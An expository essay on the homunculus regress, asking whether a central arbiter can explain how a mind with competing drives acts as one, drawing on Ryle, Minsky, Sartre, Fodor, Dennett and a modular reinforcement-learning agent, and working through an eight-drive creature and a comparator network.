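# The homunculus regress: does a central arbiter explain the unity of a mind?

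## What the objection says and what it is aimed at

The homunculus regress is an objection to one way of explaining why a mind with conflicting parts still usually behaves as a single agent. "Homunculus" is Latin for "little man", and in philosophy and psychology it means an inner part that is assumed to have the same ability the theory is meant to explain. The objection is that such a part explains too little, because the original question comes up again about the part.

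Suppose a creature has eight drives: hunger, thirst, rest, warmth, safety, company, curiosity and play. Each drive is a part of its mind in the sense that it pushes for some outcomes over others, and the whole creature is a composite of such parts. The drives share one body. One afternoon, hunger bids 7 for walking to the kitchen, rest bids 6 for lying down, curiosity bids 4 for investigating a noise outside, and the other five bid next to nothing. The body can't do all three things at once. Yet the creature does one thing and then another without dithering, and over a week it keeps itself fed and rested. A natural explanation is that a ninth component, an arbiter, takes in the bids, decides which drive gets the body and enforces the decision.

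Programs roughly like this creature exist. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues describe an agent with four drives that moved around a grid with four resources in different places. It had four internal levels, each of which fell over time unless the agent stood near the matching resource. Each level had its own learner, which earned reward only for bringing that level closer to its target. Every learner gave each possible move a value, the program added up the values for each move, and the agent made the move with the highest total, apart from an occasional random step. This agent reached its targets sooner than a single learner trained on one combined reward, and it needed almost no deliberate exploration. It also kept the other three levels steady when the experimenters held the fourth far above its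 target, starting halfway through the run. A later journal paper on the same design, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, also reports a strong benefit from giving each need its own "subagent", or part.

It's debatable whether something that only adds up four numbers counts as an arbiter. But Dulberg and colleagues also suggest adding another learning agent that re-weights the drives over time, and that clearly would be one. The homunculus objection applies to this agent because it would have to learn when hunger should matter more than rest, which is a good part of what needed explaining about the creature.

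### The viewer and the arbiter

Most people first meet the objection in a different form, as a point about seeing. Here it targets the idea that the eyes deliver an image to some place in the head, where someone looks at it. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* describes popular books of the 1920s and 1930s that drew the brain as a set of offices, with little men inside operating the machinery. It also quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on the flaw in this idea. If the little man watches a screen "using the full powers of human vision", then his own seeing requires a smaller man with a smaller screen, and so on without end.

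The inner viewer only watches, whereas the inner arbiter decides, and people appeal to the arbiter to explain the unity of a mind. The objections to the two have the same form (who controls the controller?), but a reply to one isn't automatically a reply to the other. Even if seeing involved no picture for anyone to look at, eight drives would still be competing for one body.

The arbiter is also harder to dismiss because philosophers defend something close to it. *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* (2019), an essay on Kant and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, reports her 1996 view that a person with conflicting desires must regard herself as having a self over and above those desires, which chooses between them. Otherwise the desires alone would guide her, and she would have nothing to deliberate about. Korsgaard's claim is about how a person has to see herself when she makes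 choices. She says that this demand does not come from metaphysics, so it doesn't commit her to any component in the head. Still, it's easy to move from "I must think of myself as the one who chooses" to "something in me does the choosing", and the objection applies to anyone who does.

### When a regress is vicious

An endless series is not a fault in itself. Gratton (1997), in *What is an Infinite Regress Argument?*, explains that such a series needs a general statement that applies to its own results, plus a starting case. For example, "every natural number has a greater one" and the starting case "1 is a natural number" together yield a greater number, to which the general statement applies again, and so on forever. This series is harmless. There was never any reason to think that the numbers run out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out,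 and 1 does not depend on 2 to be a number.

A regress is vicious when it leads to something false, or to something we have good reason not to accept. One of Gratton's examples resembles the case of the arbiter. Suppose that every political power is subordinate to a higher one, which has to pass a law before the lower one can. Then any law would have to go through infinitely many governments, and no law would ever pass. Laws do pass, so the supposition is wrong. In this regress, no step can be completed until the next one has been.

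In *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, Nolan argues that regresses go wrong for several reasons, at least two of which matter for the arbiter. One is that a skull is finite and can't hold infinitely many arbiters. The other is that the explanation assumes the unity it was supposed to explain.

This second complaint needs care, because explaining a thing by another thing of the same kind is often fine. Nolan's *Infinite Barbarians* gives an example from Roman history. Historians explain why the Sarmatians crossed the Danube by pressure from the Goths, and some of the Goths' movements by pressure from the Huns. It would be absurd to continue this to infinity, since the Eurasian plain is finite, but there's nothing wrong with the first two steps. Nolan contrasts this with positing a little man in the eye, which doesn't explain sight in general.

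The homunculus objection is aimed at the arbiter as an answer to a general question: how does anything with conflicting drives manage to act as one? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes explaining why one particular thing has a feature from explaining why anything has it at all, and illustrates this with a bag of sugar. Anne borrowed it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, and so on without end. Every borrower can say who lent them the bag, yet the sugar itself seems to have come from nowhere. Similarly, if there is an arbiter, its ruling for hunger can explain why a creature went to the kitchen at four o'clock. But the arbiter helps only because it already acts as one itself, so it leaves the general question unanswered.

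### The argument in three premises

Aimed at the arbiter, the objection can take the following form. This is a reconstruction, and the wording doesn't belong to any one philosopher.

1. Parts with conflicting aims act as one only if an arbiter among them settles their conflicts.
2. The arbiter must have the ability that the theory is trying to explain, that of weighing conflicting considerations and coming down on one side.
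3. Whatever weighs conflicting considerations itself consists of parts with conflicting aims.

The creature has eight conflicting drives and acts as one, so by premise 1 it contains an arbiter, A1. By premise 2, A1 weighs the case for the kitchen against the case for the bed and reaches a single verdict. By premise 3, A1 consists of parts with conflicting aims, perhaps one that favours food and another that favours sleep. But A1 gives one verdict, so its parts also act as one, and premise 1 implies that A1 contains a second arbiter, A2. The same reasoning puts A3 inside A2, and so on without end.

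The series of arbiters can't loop back on itself, so every arbiter in it is a new one. An arbiter is one part among others in the thing whose conflicts it settles, so A2 is a proper part of A1, A3 is a proper part of A2, and nothing can be a proper part of its own part. Gratton warns that many supposed regresses fail because their series can loop. For example, "Every teacher learned from a teacher" doesn't produce an endless line of teachers, because two teachers might have taught each other, or one might have taught herself.

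The regress is also of the vicious kind. A1 can't rule until A2 has settled the conflict inside A1, and A2 is waiting for A3. If all three premises were true the creature would never get to the kitchen. Real creatures do eat, so at least one premise is false. The argument doesn't determine which. (The philosopher Gilbert Ryle and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky each gave arguments from this family, with somewhat different targets.)

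The main answers differ over which premise to give up. Those who do without an arbiter deny premise 1. They can accept that the conflict has to end somewhere between wanting and moving, as Dulberg and colleagues say it must for an agent with only one body, but they deny that ending it takes a judge. Suppose a creature's hunger gives going to the kitchen a score of 7, lying down 0 and eating the biscuits beside the bed 4. Its need for rest gives the same three actions 0, 6 and 5, and its other drives don't favour any of them. The totals are 7, 6 and 9, so the creature eats the biscuits, which have the highest total. That action had the top score for neither drive, and nothing in the creature thought of it as a compromise. The four-drive program shows that a rule like this can run a body competently, though only in a toy world where the experimenters had put all four needs on an equal footing.

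Those who decompose the arbiter deny premise 2. They keep a component that settles conflicts, but they hold that simpler parts can do its job together and that none of these parts needs the full ability. Dennett replies to the regress in this way. Gratton gives an example of how such a series can end. A map of the United States half as wide as the country would itself be a landmark, so it would have to show itself, and the map on the map would have to show itself too. But each map is half as wide as the one before, so eventually one is too small to count as a landmark. That map need not be shown, and the series ends. The regress of arbiters would end in a similar way if each arbiter's parts were a bit stupider than the whole.

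The remaining answer is to deny premise 3 by giving the arbiter one simple aim. Suppose it wants only to keep the body alive until next week. It treats hunger and tiredness as facts about the body, as a bookkeeper treats two bills, and neither moves it. It therefore has no inner conflict for an A2 to settle. Premise 3 is probably the least obvious of the three. The best argument for it is that nothing can weigh two claims properly without being moved by both, but the bookkeeper looks like a counterexample.

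These answers are not sharply distinct. Someone who calls the adding-up of values an arbiter will say that the four-drive program refutes premise 2, while someone who doesn't will say that it refutes premise 1. The choice makes little difference, because the series stops either way.

### Competence and motive

Premise 2 mentions a single ability, but an arbiter needs both the competence to judge and a motive to judge one way rather than another. To judge competently, it must take in the bids, track how long the body has gone without food, and estimate the effects of missing a nap. Two arbiters with the same information and skill could still decide differently. One might give control of the body to the drive with the highest bid, which is hunger, so the creature walks to the kitchen. The other might favour the drive that has waited longest, which is rest, so the creature lies down. Neither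 is mistaken about the facts, and making them more intelligent would not make them agree.

Explaining an arbiter's competence may therefore leave its motive unexplained. If an engineer breaks the first arbiter down into comparators so simple that none of them needs any intelligence, that explains how it finds the highest bid, but not why the creature contains something that looks for the highest bid rather than the longest wait. In the four-drive program, the motive came from the experimenters, who gave all four levels the same starting point and the same target and added the values without weights. Dulberg and colleagues propose a learning arbiter, which would need a reward of its own to learn from. They don't say what that reward would be, though it would largely determine which drives the arbiter came to favour.

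A motive also doesn't provide the intelligence needed to act on it. An arbiter that cares only about surviving until next week still has to work out whether food or sleep will serve that goal better this afternoon, which may take a lot of intelligence.

The arbiter's motives can also start a regress. If the arbiter takes its motives from the eight drives, it inherits their conflict, and something else has to settle it. If it has a motive of its own, it starts to look like a ninth drive that is stronger than the other eight, and the creature acts as one only because the same drive always wins.

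## The case that an inner ruler explains nothing

The best-known argument against an inner ruler is about competence rather than conflicting drives. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an act is intelligent only because an inner act of thinking came before it and steered it. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook from it, and a chess player must run through the rules and tactical maxims before she can make a good move.

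People who posit an arbiter often say that the drives only supply urges, and that the creature behaves sensibly because the arbiter considers the case and makes a sensible ruling. If Ryle is right that good sense can't always come from an earlier exercise of good sense, this explanation has the same problem.

### Rules that need sense to apply

Ryle begins by noting that people do many things well without being able to state the rules for them. A witty person makes good jokes and notices bad ones, but can't give a recipe for them. People reasoned soundly and caught fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules. A defender of the legend can answer that the inner thinking is too quick to notice, so Ryle adds what he calls the crucial objection, which applies however quick or hidden the thinking is.

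Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering what to do, that considering would need an earlier act of the same kind, and so on, so nobody could ever begin.

Ryle finds this regress in ordinary action, both in choosing a maxim and in applying it. A man about to swim out to someone who is drowning knows thousands of maxims, including cooking recipes and rules of formal logic. If a recipe came to mind, his thinking would be silly. Picking out the relevant maxim therefore already takes sense, and it would be absurd to require that he first reflect on how best to reflect. He must then apply the maxim, which is general and can't include every detail of his situation. Similarly, a soldier doesn't become a shrewd general just by accepting Clausewitz's strategic principles, because he also has to know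 how to apply them, and accepting more principles won't teach him that.

An arbiter with a rule book has the same difficulty. Suppose one of its rules is "safety comes before food", and there is a noise outside while the creature is on its way to the kitchen. The arbiter has to decide whether the safety rule or the curiosity rule applies and, if it's the safety rule, whether the noise is a threat or just a neighbour's cat. If a further rule says that loud noises after dark are threats, the arbiter still has to judge whether this noise is loud and whether dusk counts as dark. Eventually, something in the arbiter has to get the answer right without consulting another rule.

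Ryle accepts that people often think before they act, and that a chess player may need some time for it. But he claims that an act doesn't get its intelligence from this earlier thinking. A clown who trips on purpose, at the right moment and without hurting himself, does one clever thing, with no second, hidden act that contains the cleverness. If even one thing can act sensibly without an inner adviser, then sensible action doesn't in general require one. Someone who still wants to posit a central arbiter needs a more specific reason.

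### Knowing a rule without considering it

The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that the regress never starts. In their summary, which *Against Intellectualism* quotes, Ryle argues that if knowing how to do something were a kind of factual knowledge, using it would require contemplating a proposition, or statement of fact. But contemplating a proposition is itself an action, so it would require contemplating another proposition, and so on.

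Stanley and Williamson object that people use factual knowledge all the time without contemplating it. They rely on the philosopher Carl Ginet, who pointed out that someone who opens a door by turning the knob shows that she knows the knob will open it, even if she doesn't say so to herself. *Stanley and Williamson*, a set of course notes on their paper, argues that it wouldn't help Ryle to say she contemplates this fact in some thin sense, because contemplating would then be no more an intentional action than digesting food is. Like digesting, it wouldn't draw on know-how, so it would need no earlier act of contemplation and the regress would stop at once.

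Stanley later defended the view that know-how is factual knowledge in his book *Know How*. According to a review, he holds that knowing how to do something is knowing, of a certain way of doing it, that one could do it in that way. An arbiter could have such knowledge built in. "Safety comes before food" might describe how the arbiter works without being a sentence it has to look up, and then there would be no looking up to explain.

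Stanley also complains that Ryle attacked a straw man, since it's "manifestly absurd" to think that people recite propositions before everything they do intelligently. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, replies that G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing, two British philosophers whose books Ryle owned, held views very much like the legend. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* defends Ryle differently, arguing that he left his opponents unnamed because he was after mistakes just below the surface of reflective thought, which everybody scoffs at once someone points them out but few people avoid. That seems right about the arbiter, since hardly anyone would defend a little judge in the head, yet "something in me decided" sounds natural.

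None of this shows that Ryle's argument works against Stanley's more careful view, though Ryle did anticipate part of that view. Kremer reports that Ryle discussed the suggestion that people know the rules "implicitly", and objected that someone can accept the rules openly and still act stupidly. It's hard to see why knowing the rules implicitly would be enough if knowing them openly isn't.

Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, take this answer further. They point out that Stanley misquotes Ryle, making him appear to reject the everyday idea that a person who acts intelligently is thinking what she is doing. Ryle accepts that idea, and he needn't deny Ginet's point about the doorknob either. On their reading, the problem is that a person who knows many facts still has to act on what she knows and settle on one course of action among several. If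 she needs more factual knowledge to do this, the regress returns, whether she contemplates that knowledge or merely has it. If an automatic mechanism does it for her, they argue, we are no longer entitled to call the act intelligent, because the mechanism, like a well-regulated clock, meets a standard without applying it. *Problems with Intellectualism* likewise argues that Stanley can't adequately account for skilled action by ending the regress with automatic mechanisms.

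Stanley and Williamson seem to have stopped the regress of inner acts. Ryle's defenders are right that a stored rule, even a tacit one, doesn't settle when to use it. But the regress proves only that the selecting can't always be the work of an earlier intelligent act, and they also need the stronger claim that nothing unintelligent could do the selecting for an intelligent act. According to Kremer, Ian Gallie made a related point in 1948, which was that even if every intelligent practical act needed an intelligent thought behind it, that thought might not need another. Jerry Fodor later based his answer to Ryle on this gap. An intelligent arbiter is therefore still possible, provided that its intelligence doesn't come from another arbiter.

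### Acts of will

The third chapter of *The Concept of Mind* moves from judging to willing and argues against volitions, the inner acts of will that are supposed to turn decisions into movements. On this view, a man wills to pull a trigger, and this act makes his finger move. Philosophers also used volitions to explain why some acts are voluntary, and so why we can blame people for them.

Ryle first points out that nobody reports having performed five quick and easy volitions before lunch, and that people who believe in volitions can't say how many it takes to recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. He then argues that the theory leads to a regress. People do mental things voluntarily too, such as concentrating on algebra, so some mental acts must also come from volitions. Suppose a man pulls a trigger because he willed it. If he couldn't help willing it, it would be absurd to call the pulling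 voluntary. If he could help it, then by the theory his volition came from an earlier volition, and that one from another, without end.

A defender can say that "voluntary" and "involuntary" don't apply to volitions at all. Ryle answers that "virtuous" and "wicked" presumably don't apply to them either, which would be awkward for moralists who base praise and blame on volitions, but isn't a contradiction. Perhaps a volition makes an act voluntary in the way a signature makes a contract binding, without needing to be signed itself, and we blame people for the act. The defender then has to explain how a volition differs from a nervous tic, which also starts inside the body and moves a finger, without saying that the person chose the volition but not the tic.

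Ryle also considers whether a volition might simply be a choice between alternatives, which is very close to what an arbiter produces. He objects that most voluntary acts don't follow any indecision, and that choosing is itself voluntary, so it would require a prior choice. People also make choices and then fail to act on them, as when someone resolves to get out of bed but stays there.

This last objection is a problem for the arbiter because it has to enforce its rulings as well as make them. Suppose the arbiter rules that the creature should go to the kitchen, but the need for rest keeps it in bed. If the arbiter has to push against that need, it becomes another competitor in the contest it was meant to settle. Ryle's own account of strength of will has no enforcer. He describes it as a tendency to stick to tasks without getting distracted or discouraged, and a resolute person may never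 have made a resolution. This describes a steady person well, but it doesn't explain how a creature with eight drives becomes steady.

### The visitor who asks for the university

Ryle thought people look for hidden inner causes because of what he called a category mistake, which is treating something of one logical type as if it belonged to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* adapts an example from him in which a woman comes home in a Chevrolet and a flood of tears, and someone concludes that she came home in two things.

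His longer example is a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is, expecting one more building. The university is just the way everything the visitor has already seen is organised.

A visitor to the eight-drive creature might see how each drive makes its bids, how the bids combine, and how the winning action reaches the legs, and then ask where the self is that holds it all together. If she expects a ninth item alongside the eight drives, she is making the same mistake, because the creature's acting as one is a matter of how its drives work together. Another of Ryle's examples may fit even better. A foreigner at his first cricket match sees who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do the jobs they have,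 not a further job.

Ryle's example doesn't show that a mind lacks a central arbiter. Oxford has a vice-chancellor, and a visitor who asks for the vice-chancellor's office isn't confused. Whether a creature contains a part that settles conflicts is likewise a question of fact, which no point about categories can answer. The mistake would be to find such a part and conclude that it is the self. The example also doesn't explain how a mind holds together. Ryle says that the visitor has seen the university once he has seen its units and understood how they are coordinated, but in a mind the coordination is the part that is hard to explain.

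Ryle aimed the example at Descartes' picture of the mind as a second thing alongside the body, but he comments on inner rulers in a historical note at the end of the same chapter. Before Descartes, he says, people described the mind's faculties as if they were political superiors and subordinates, who ruled, obeyed, collaborated and rebelled. He calls this "the old myth of dictations, deferences and disobediences", and considers even Descartes' hidden mental machinery an improvement on it. The arbiter belongs to this older picture. But Ryle gives no argument against the picture in the note, and a political comparison could still be useful if someone spelled out what in the mind corresponds to ruling and obeying.

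### An answer that fits every question

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky describes a "remote-control Self", both viewer and arbiter, that sits in the head, watches what the senses project onto an inner screen, considers what to do and sends signals back out to the body. Minsky gives the usual regress, in which the Self needs a screen and a smaller Self of its own. He then adds a simpler objection, that a single, central Self wouldn't explain anything in any case because it has no parts from which to build an explanation.

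This second point doesn't depend on a regress. If the Self has no parts, it can't have conflicting parts, so it needs no further arbiter and the series stops after one step. But we still don't know how the creature decides. We can explain how a clock keeps time by describing the spring, the gears and how each moves the next. We can only report that a Self without parts decided. If the creature goes to the kitchen, we say its Self chose the kitchen, and we would have said the same about the bed if it had gone there instead.

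Minsky (2005), in *The Self*, a draft chapter for a later book, shows that people can use the idea of a Self to answer very different questions about the mind. They can say that vision works because the Self looks out through the eyes, that memory works because the Self knows how to recall whatever is relevant, and that the Self guides a person through life by supplying the goals and then solving the problems. An answer that fits three unrelated questions equally well tells us very little about any of them, and Minsky thinks that it also discourages people from looking further. He still finds the idea useful, because a person has one body, which can't be in two places at once, and because without the idea of an individual we would have no sense of responsibility.

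Minsky's slogan is a little too strong. An electron has no known parts, yet physicists explain a great deal with it because they can state exactly how it behaves. The remote-control Self explains nothing because nobody has said how it behaves, beyond "sensibly". An arbiter that always gives control of the body to the drive that has waited longest does explain something, even before anyone looks inside it. If rest has waited six hours and hunger five, the creature should lie down, and if it walks to the kitchen, the theory is wrong. The Self could explain something too, but only if someone stated how it behaves in all the situations a sensible person can handle, which would require solving most of the original problem.

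### The censor

Sigmund Freud's censor is the closest classical case of an arbiter with its own aims, unlike Minsky's Self and Ryle's inner thinker, which don't want anything in particular. The censor decides which wishes may enter consciousness, and it keeps the unacceptable ones out or lets them through only in disguise.

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre came to the psychoanalytic censor through the puzzle of self-deception, which he called bad faith. An ordinary lie takes two people, one who knows the truth and one who doesn't. A person who lies to herself has to play both roles. She must know the truth exactly in order to hide it carefully, yet it must be hidden from her. Psychoanalysis appears to solve the puzzle by dividing her into a wish, a conscious ego that doesn't know about the wish, and a censor between them, which Sartre compares to a border post with passport and customs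 checks. On this account, the ego is deceived but doesn't do the deceiving.

Sartre replies that the puzzle has only moved into the censor. When a patient becomes evasive just as the analyst gets close to the truth, the censor must be what is resisting, because the conscious ego doesn't know what the analyst is close to and the wish is trying to get out. The censor must know what it is hiding in order to notice that the questions are getting close. It must also tell one wish from another, because it allows hunger, thirst and sleepiness into consciousness. Recognising a forbidden wish isn't enough, since a librarian can recognise a banned book and still leave it on the shelf. The censor has to treat the wish as something to hide, so it needs a motive as well as knowledge.

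Sartre concludes that the censor is itself in bad faith, since it has to be aware of the wish in order not to be aware of it. This last step is the weakest. It relies on his view that a mind is a single consciousness that can't help being aware of what it is doing, and someone who believes in the censor will reject that view. If the censor really is a separate part, it can know about the wish and lie to the ego without deceiving itself. But then the censor is a second mind, with its own knowledge, aims and tactics, and a theory meant to explain one mind now has two. Boag reports that Freud explicitly rejected the idea of several knowers in one head, and suggested instead that a single consciousness alternates between different groups of thoughts. In 1923 Freud assigned defence to an unconscious part of the ego.

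A simpler defense of the censor is to deny that it needs to know or want anything. A vending machine rejects foreign coins and can mistakenly accept a good forgery, but nobody supposes that it understands money. Sartre's patient, however, resists in more varied ways than a vending machine does. She changes the subject, then invents a dream, then stops coming. The more the censor's tactics vary with the analyst's, the harder it is to explain them without crediting it with some grasp of what it is hiding. The comparison also leaves out the motive. The machine refuses foreign coins because its manufacturer wanted to be paid, so calling the censor mechanical would still not explain why it blocks these wishes and not others.

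Sartre also explained why people like to imagine an inner ruler. If a "little God" inside me owns my freedom, my choices come from it, and I can regard them almost as I would another person's. He thought this idea was reassuring but false. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff (2026), in *'A Perpetually Disintegrating Synthesis'*, explain that Sartre distinguished the Ego, an object that people find when they reflect on themselves, from being a self, which is something a person does. The Ego is "only the sign of a personality" and doesn't make anyone a person. Sartre's explanation of the appeal of inner rulers adds nothing to the case against the censor, because a comforting idea can still be true.

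### Which arbiters survive

These arguments allow for a mind that contains something in charge, though they are often taken to rule it out. Ryle's regress rules out an arbiter whose good sense is the source of all the creature's good sense, if the arbiter's own good sense has to come from the same kind of source. Minsky's complaint rules out an arbiter about which we know only that it decides well. Someone who explains the eight-drive creature by saying that its "true self" weighs the drives and chooses wisely makes both mistakes.

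The regress objection doesn't rule out an arbiter that follows a stated and fairly stupid procedure. The rule "give the body to the drive that has waited longest" needs a clock and a comparison, and neither has to be sensible in the way the creature is. The objection also allows an arbiter that settles only one kind of conflict. If an animal always freezes when fear and hunger are both strong, the right explanation might be a part that shuts down feeding whenever fear passes a certain level, whatever explains the rest of the animal's behaviour.

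The hard case is an arbiter that, like the censor, is clever and has aims of its own. Ryle, Minsky and Sartre do not prove that such a part is impossible. But a theory that includes one has to explain how the part knows what it knows, without tacitly giving it the abilities of a whole person. The theory also has to explain where the part's aims come from, because an account of how the censor recognises every forbidden wish would not explain why it wants those wishes hidden.

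## The case for replacing the arbiter with simpler parts

Someone who believes in an intelligent arbiter can avoid giving it all the abilities of a person by dividing its job among simpler parts. If those parts still need intelligence, she divides their jobs too, until the remaining jobs need none. Philosophers call this functional decomposition, which means explaining an ability by breaking it into simpler tasks and showing how they connect.

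### From little men to adders

The psychologist Fred Attneave made an early case for this approach in "In Defense of Homunculi" (1961). His main point was that we get a regress "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything" (quoted in Nizami 2017, *Reductionism ad absurdum*). He accepted homunculi inside homunculi, provided that each one did some work that the next one in did not. He also suggested that for any behaviour there must be at least one neuron that "decides" whether to start it, in response to the sense organs and other neurons. An animal could then have as many of these neurons as it has behaviours, and none of them would control the whole animal.

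Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, described a little man who keeps a library in your head. When you want to tie your shoes, he fetches the volume on shoe-tying, reads the instruction to take the left end of the lace in the left hand, and pushes a button labeled with those words. Wheels and levers then move your hand. Although this sounds like something Ryle would have made up to ridicule the intellectualist legend, Fodor argued that the explanation lies in the instructions and not in the little man, who is only a "representative pro tem", a stand-in for mental faculties that psychologists couldn't yet describe.

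Fodor also showed how to start replacing the stand-in. Instead of pushing a button, the little man could telephone a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces. One of the foreman's workers looks for signs of a shoelace in the sensory input, while another bends the fingers of the left hand. As Fodor admits, the foreman's job is a small version of the little man's. It's still progress, because the foreman only has to know about grasping and his workers don't have to know that shoes exist.

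Ryle's regress threatens this story if the little man needs one set of instructions for doing a thing and another for doing it well. He would then need instructions for speaking Latin, for speaking it well, for doing *that* well, and so on. Fodor replies that the library has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking it fluently, and none called "Being Intelligent". Someone who speaks Latin well is doing the same thing as someone who speaks it badly, only better. In the same way, an arbiter needs a procedure for choosing between drives, but not a second one for choosing sensibly.

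Dennett gave the best-known version of the approach in *Brainstorms* (1978). In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he quoted the central passage and said he still thought it was basically right. He describes a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. She begins with a flow chart of "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like", each of which is a homunculus. She then breaks each one down into smaller and less clever homunculi, until she reaches some that only have to "pick the larger of two numbers when directed to". A machine can do that, so she no longer needs the homunculi. Dennett calls this discharging them.

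According to *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018), the philosopher William Lycan later named the view homuncular functionalism. In Lycan's summary, a single homunculus with the whole ability explains nothing, while a team whose members are "more specialized and less talented" can explain something.

### Four conditions

Not every flow chart discharges its homunculi. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, finds three requirements in Dennett, Fodor and Lycan. The parts' abilities must differ from the ability of the whole, they must be simpler, and the division must continue until no part needs any intelligence. Michael Dawson, a cognitive scientist whose textbook Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, draws on, also wants a principled reason for the division to stop, and an account of how physical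 parts could carry out the last functions. With an addition about the connections between parts, these requirements come to four conditions:

1. Each part does less than the whole it belongs to.
2. The chain of parts within parts is finite.
3. The last parts need no intelligence.
4. The connections between the parts don't supply the missing ability.

The chain has to be finite as well as descending, because a quantity can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. An arbiter might contain another with half its skill, which contains another with a quarter of it, and so on forever. Each would be less skilled than the last, but the creature would never reach a decision.

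The condition about connections matters because someone can make all the parts stupid by moving the intelligence into whatever links them. Suppose an arbiter consists of simple switches, but every morning something rewires them to suit what the creature will need that day. Whatever does the rewiring is now doing the arbiter's job, even though it isn't listed as one of the parts.

### Seven comparators

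The eight-drive creature might have an arbiter that gives the body to the drive with the highest bid. Seven comparators can replace this arbiter. Each receives two bids and passes on the larger, or the left-hand one if they are equal. On the afternoon when hunger bids 7, rest 6 and curiosity 4, thirst and safety bid 1 each, and the other three drives bid nothing.

| Round | Bids compared | Bid passed on |
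| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | hunger 7, thirst 1 | hunger 7 |
| 1 | rest 6, warmth 0 | rest 6 |
| 1 | safety 1, company 0 | safety 1 |
| 1 | curiosity 4, play 0 | curiosity 4 |
| 2 | hunger 7, rest 6 | hunger 7 |
| 2 | safety 1, curiosity 4 | curiosity 4 |
| 3 | hunger 7, curiosity 4 | hunger 7 |

The network always finds the highest bid, because the highest bid can't lose a comparison. It takes seven comparators to reduce eight bids to one, because each comparator eliminates one bid. A creature with a thousand drives would need 999 comparators but only ten rounds.

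Each comparator receives at most two bids and doesn't need to represent hunger as hunger. It can just record whether the larger bid came from the left or the right. The last comparator records "left", so the winner came from the left-hand comparator in the second round. That comparator and the one before it also record "left", which leads back to the first drive in the row. The same three signals can open a path from that drive to the legs. As Dennett put it in a review that Tanney quotes, a computer's command to dig goes "straight to the shovel", without a middleman who has to understand it and obey.

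Dennett stops here, but we could go further. In binary, 7 is 111 and 6 is 110. To find the larger number, a circuit compares the digits from left to right until it finds a pair that differs, which here is the last pair. The number with the 1 in that place is larger. A few switches can do this, and a clock that ticks once a second can do the "directing" that Dennett mentions.

The network meets the four conditions. Comparing two bids is a simpler task than finding the highest of eight, the chain ends after a step or two, and a switch needs no intelligence. The wiring stays the same whatever the bids are, so the connections between the comparators need no intelligence either.

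### What the comparators leave out

A creature with this network can still behave stupidly, because the network only compares the bids it receives. Suppose the noise outside is a burglar, but safety bids 1 because it has misclassified him as the neighbour's cat. The comparators will correctly give hunger control of the body, and the creature will walk past the burglar to the kitchen. Much of the good sense we credited to the arbiter therefore has to be in the bids. Hunger's bid might come from something as simple as a gauge of how empty the stomach is, but a good bid from safety requires telling burglars from cats, which the network doesn't explain.

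The bids also have to be on the same scale. If rest multiplied all its bids by ten, it would bid 60 this afternoon. If hunger could never bid more than 10, the creature would then stay in bed until it starved, even though every comparator worked perfectly. Putting hunger and tiredness on one scale settles in advance how much hunger outweighs a given amount of tiredness, which is a good part of the weighing the arbiter was meant to do. Natural selection could set the scale without an inner judge, by removing creatures whose scales let them starve. But that explanation is about the creature's ancestors, and nobody could find it by examining the creature's wiring.

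The comparators don't explain who wired the network, or for what purpose. A comparator that passes on the smaller of two numbers is just as simple as one that passes on the larger, and seven of the first kind would make a creature that always does whatever it has least reason to do. So the comparators explain how the arbiter is able to choose, but not why it favors the option it has most reason to take.

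Nizami reports a remark by the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg that all the interesting work of planning and debugging happens in the programmer's mind, so the programmer is the computer's homunculus. The remark is partly right, because the programmer's skill helps explain how the network came to exist. But the regress was about what has to happen inside the creature each time it chooses, and a running program no longer needs its programmer. We would still have to explain the intelligence of a person who built the network, but if natural selection built it, there is no designer's intelligence to explain.

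### A box that keeps the whole ability

The comparators differ from a flow chart with three boxes, in which a "collector" gathers the eight bids, an "evaluator" determines which drive matters most in the circumstances, and an "enforcer" gives that drive control of the body. An engineer could build the collector and the enforcer, but the evaluator has the entire ability that we wanted to explain.

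This flow chart literally meets Attneave's condition that each part do less, since the evaluator doesn't gather bids or control the legs as the arbiter did. We could go on to take out a "formatter" that puts the bids in order, leaving a "core evaluator" that does even less. Each new evaluator would have fewer tasks than the last, without our ever explaining how the judging is done. The condition therefore has to mean that each part has less of the ability in question. Nizami quotes the psychologists Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver, who had a similar worry that theories of mental control might leave the homunculus "merely fractionated" and not dissolved.

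An unexplained box like the evaluator can still be useful, and it does harm only when someone mistakes its label for an explanation. Dennett notes that drawing a box in a flow chart specifies a function but not how it is carried out. Fodor says that assigning a function to a little man makes explicit that we don't know the mechanism.

Dennett had a practical test for telling the two apart. If the program works, he wrote, we can be certain that no homunculi remain. This is a good test, because nobody can run a box that contains only a label. But we may not understand a program that passes it. An engineer could fill the evaluator box with a neural network trained on thousands of examples of good choices. If the program then ran well, we would know that it contained no little man and that the regress ended somewhere, but we might not know where it ended or how the program weighed hunger against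 rest. Tanney reports Dawson's view that a researcher who trains such a network still has to work out what procedure it uses before the network can explain anything about human thinking. She adds that the trainer decides which answers count as right.

### Rules and numbers without a reader

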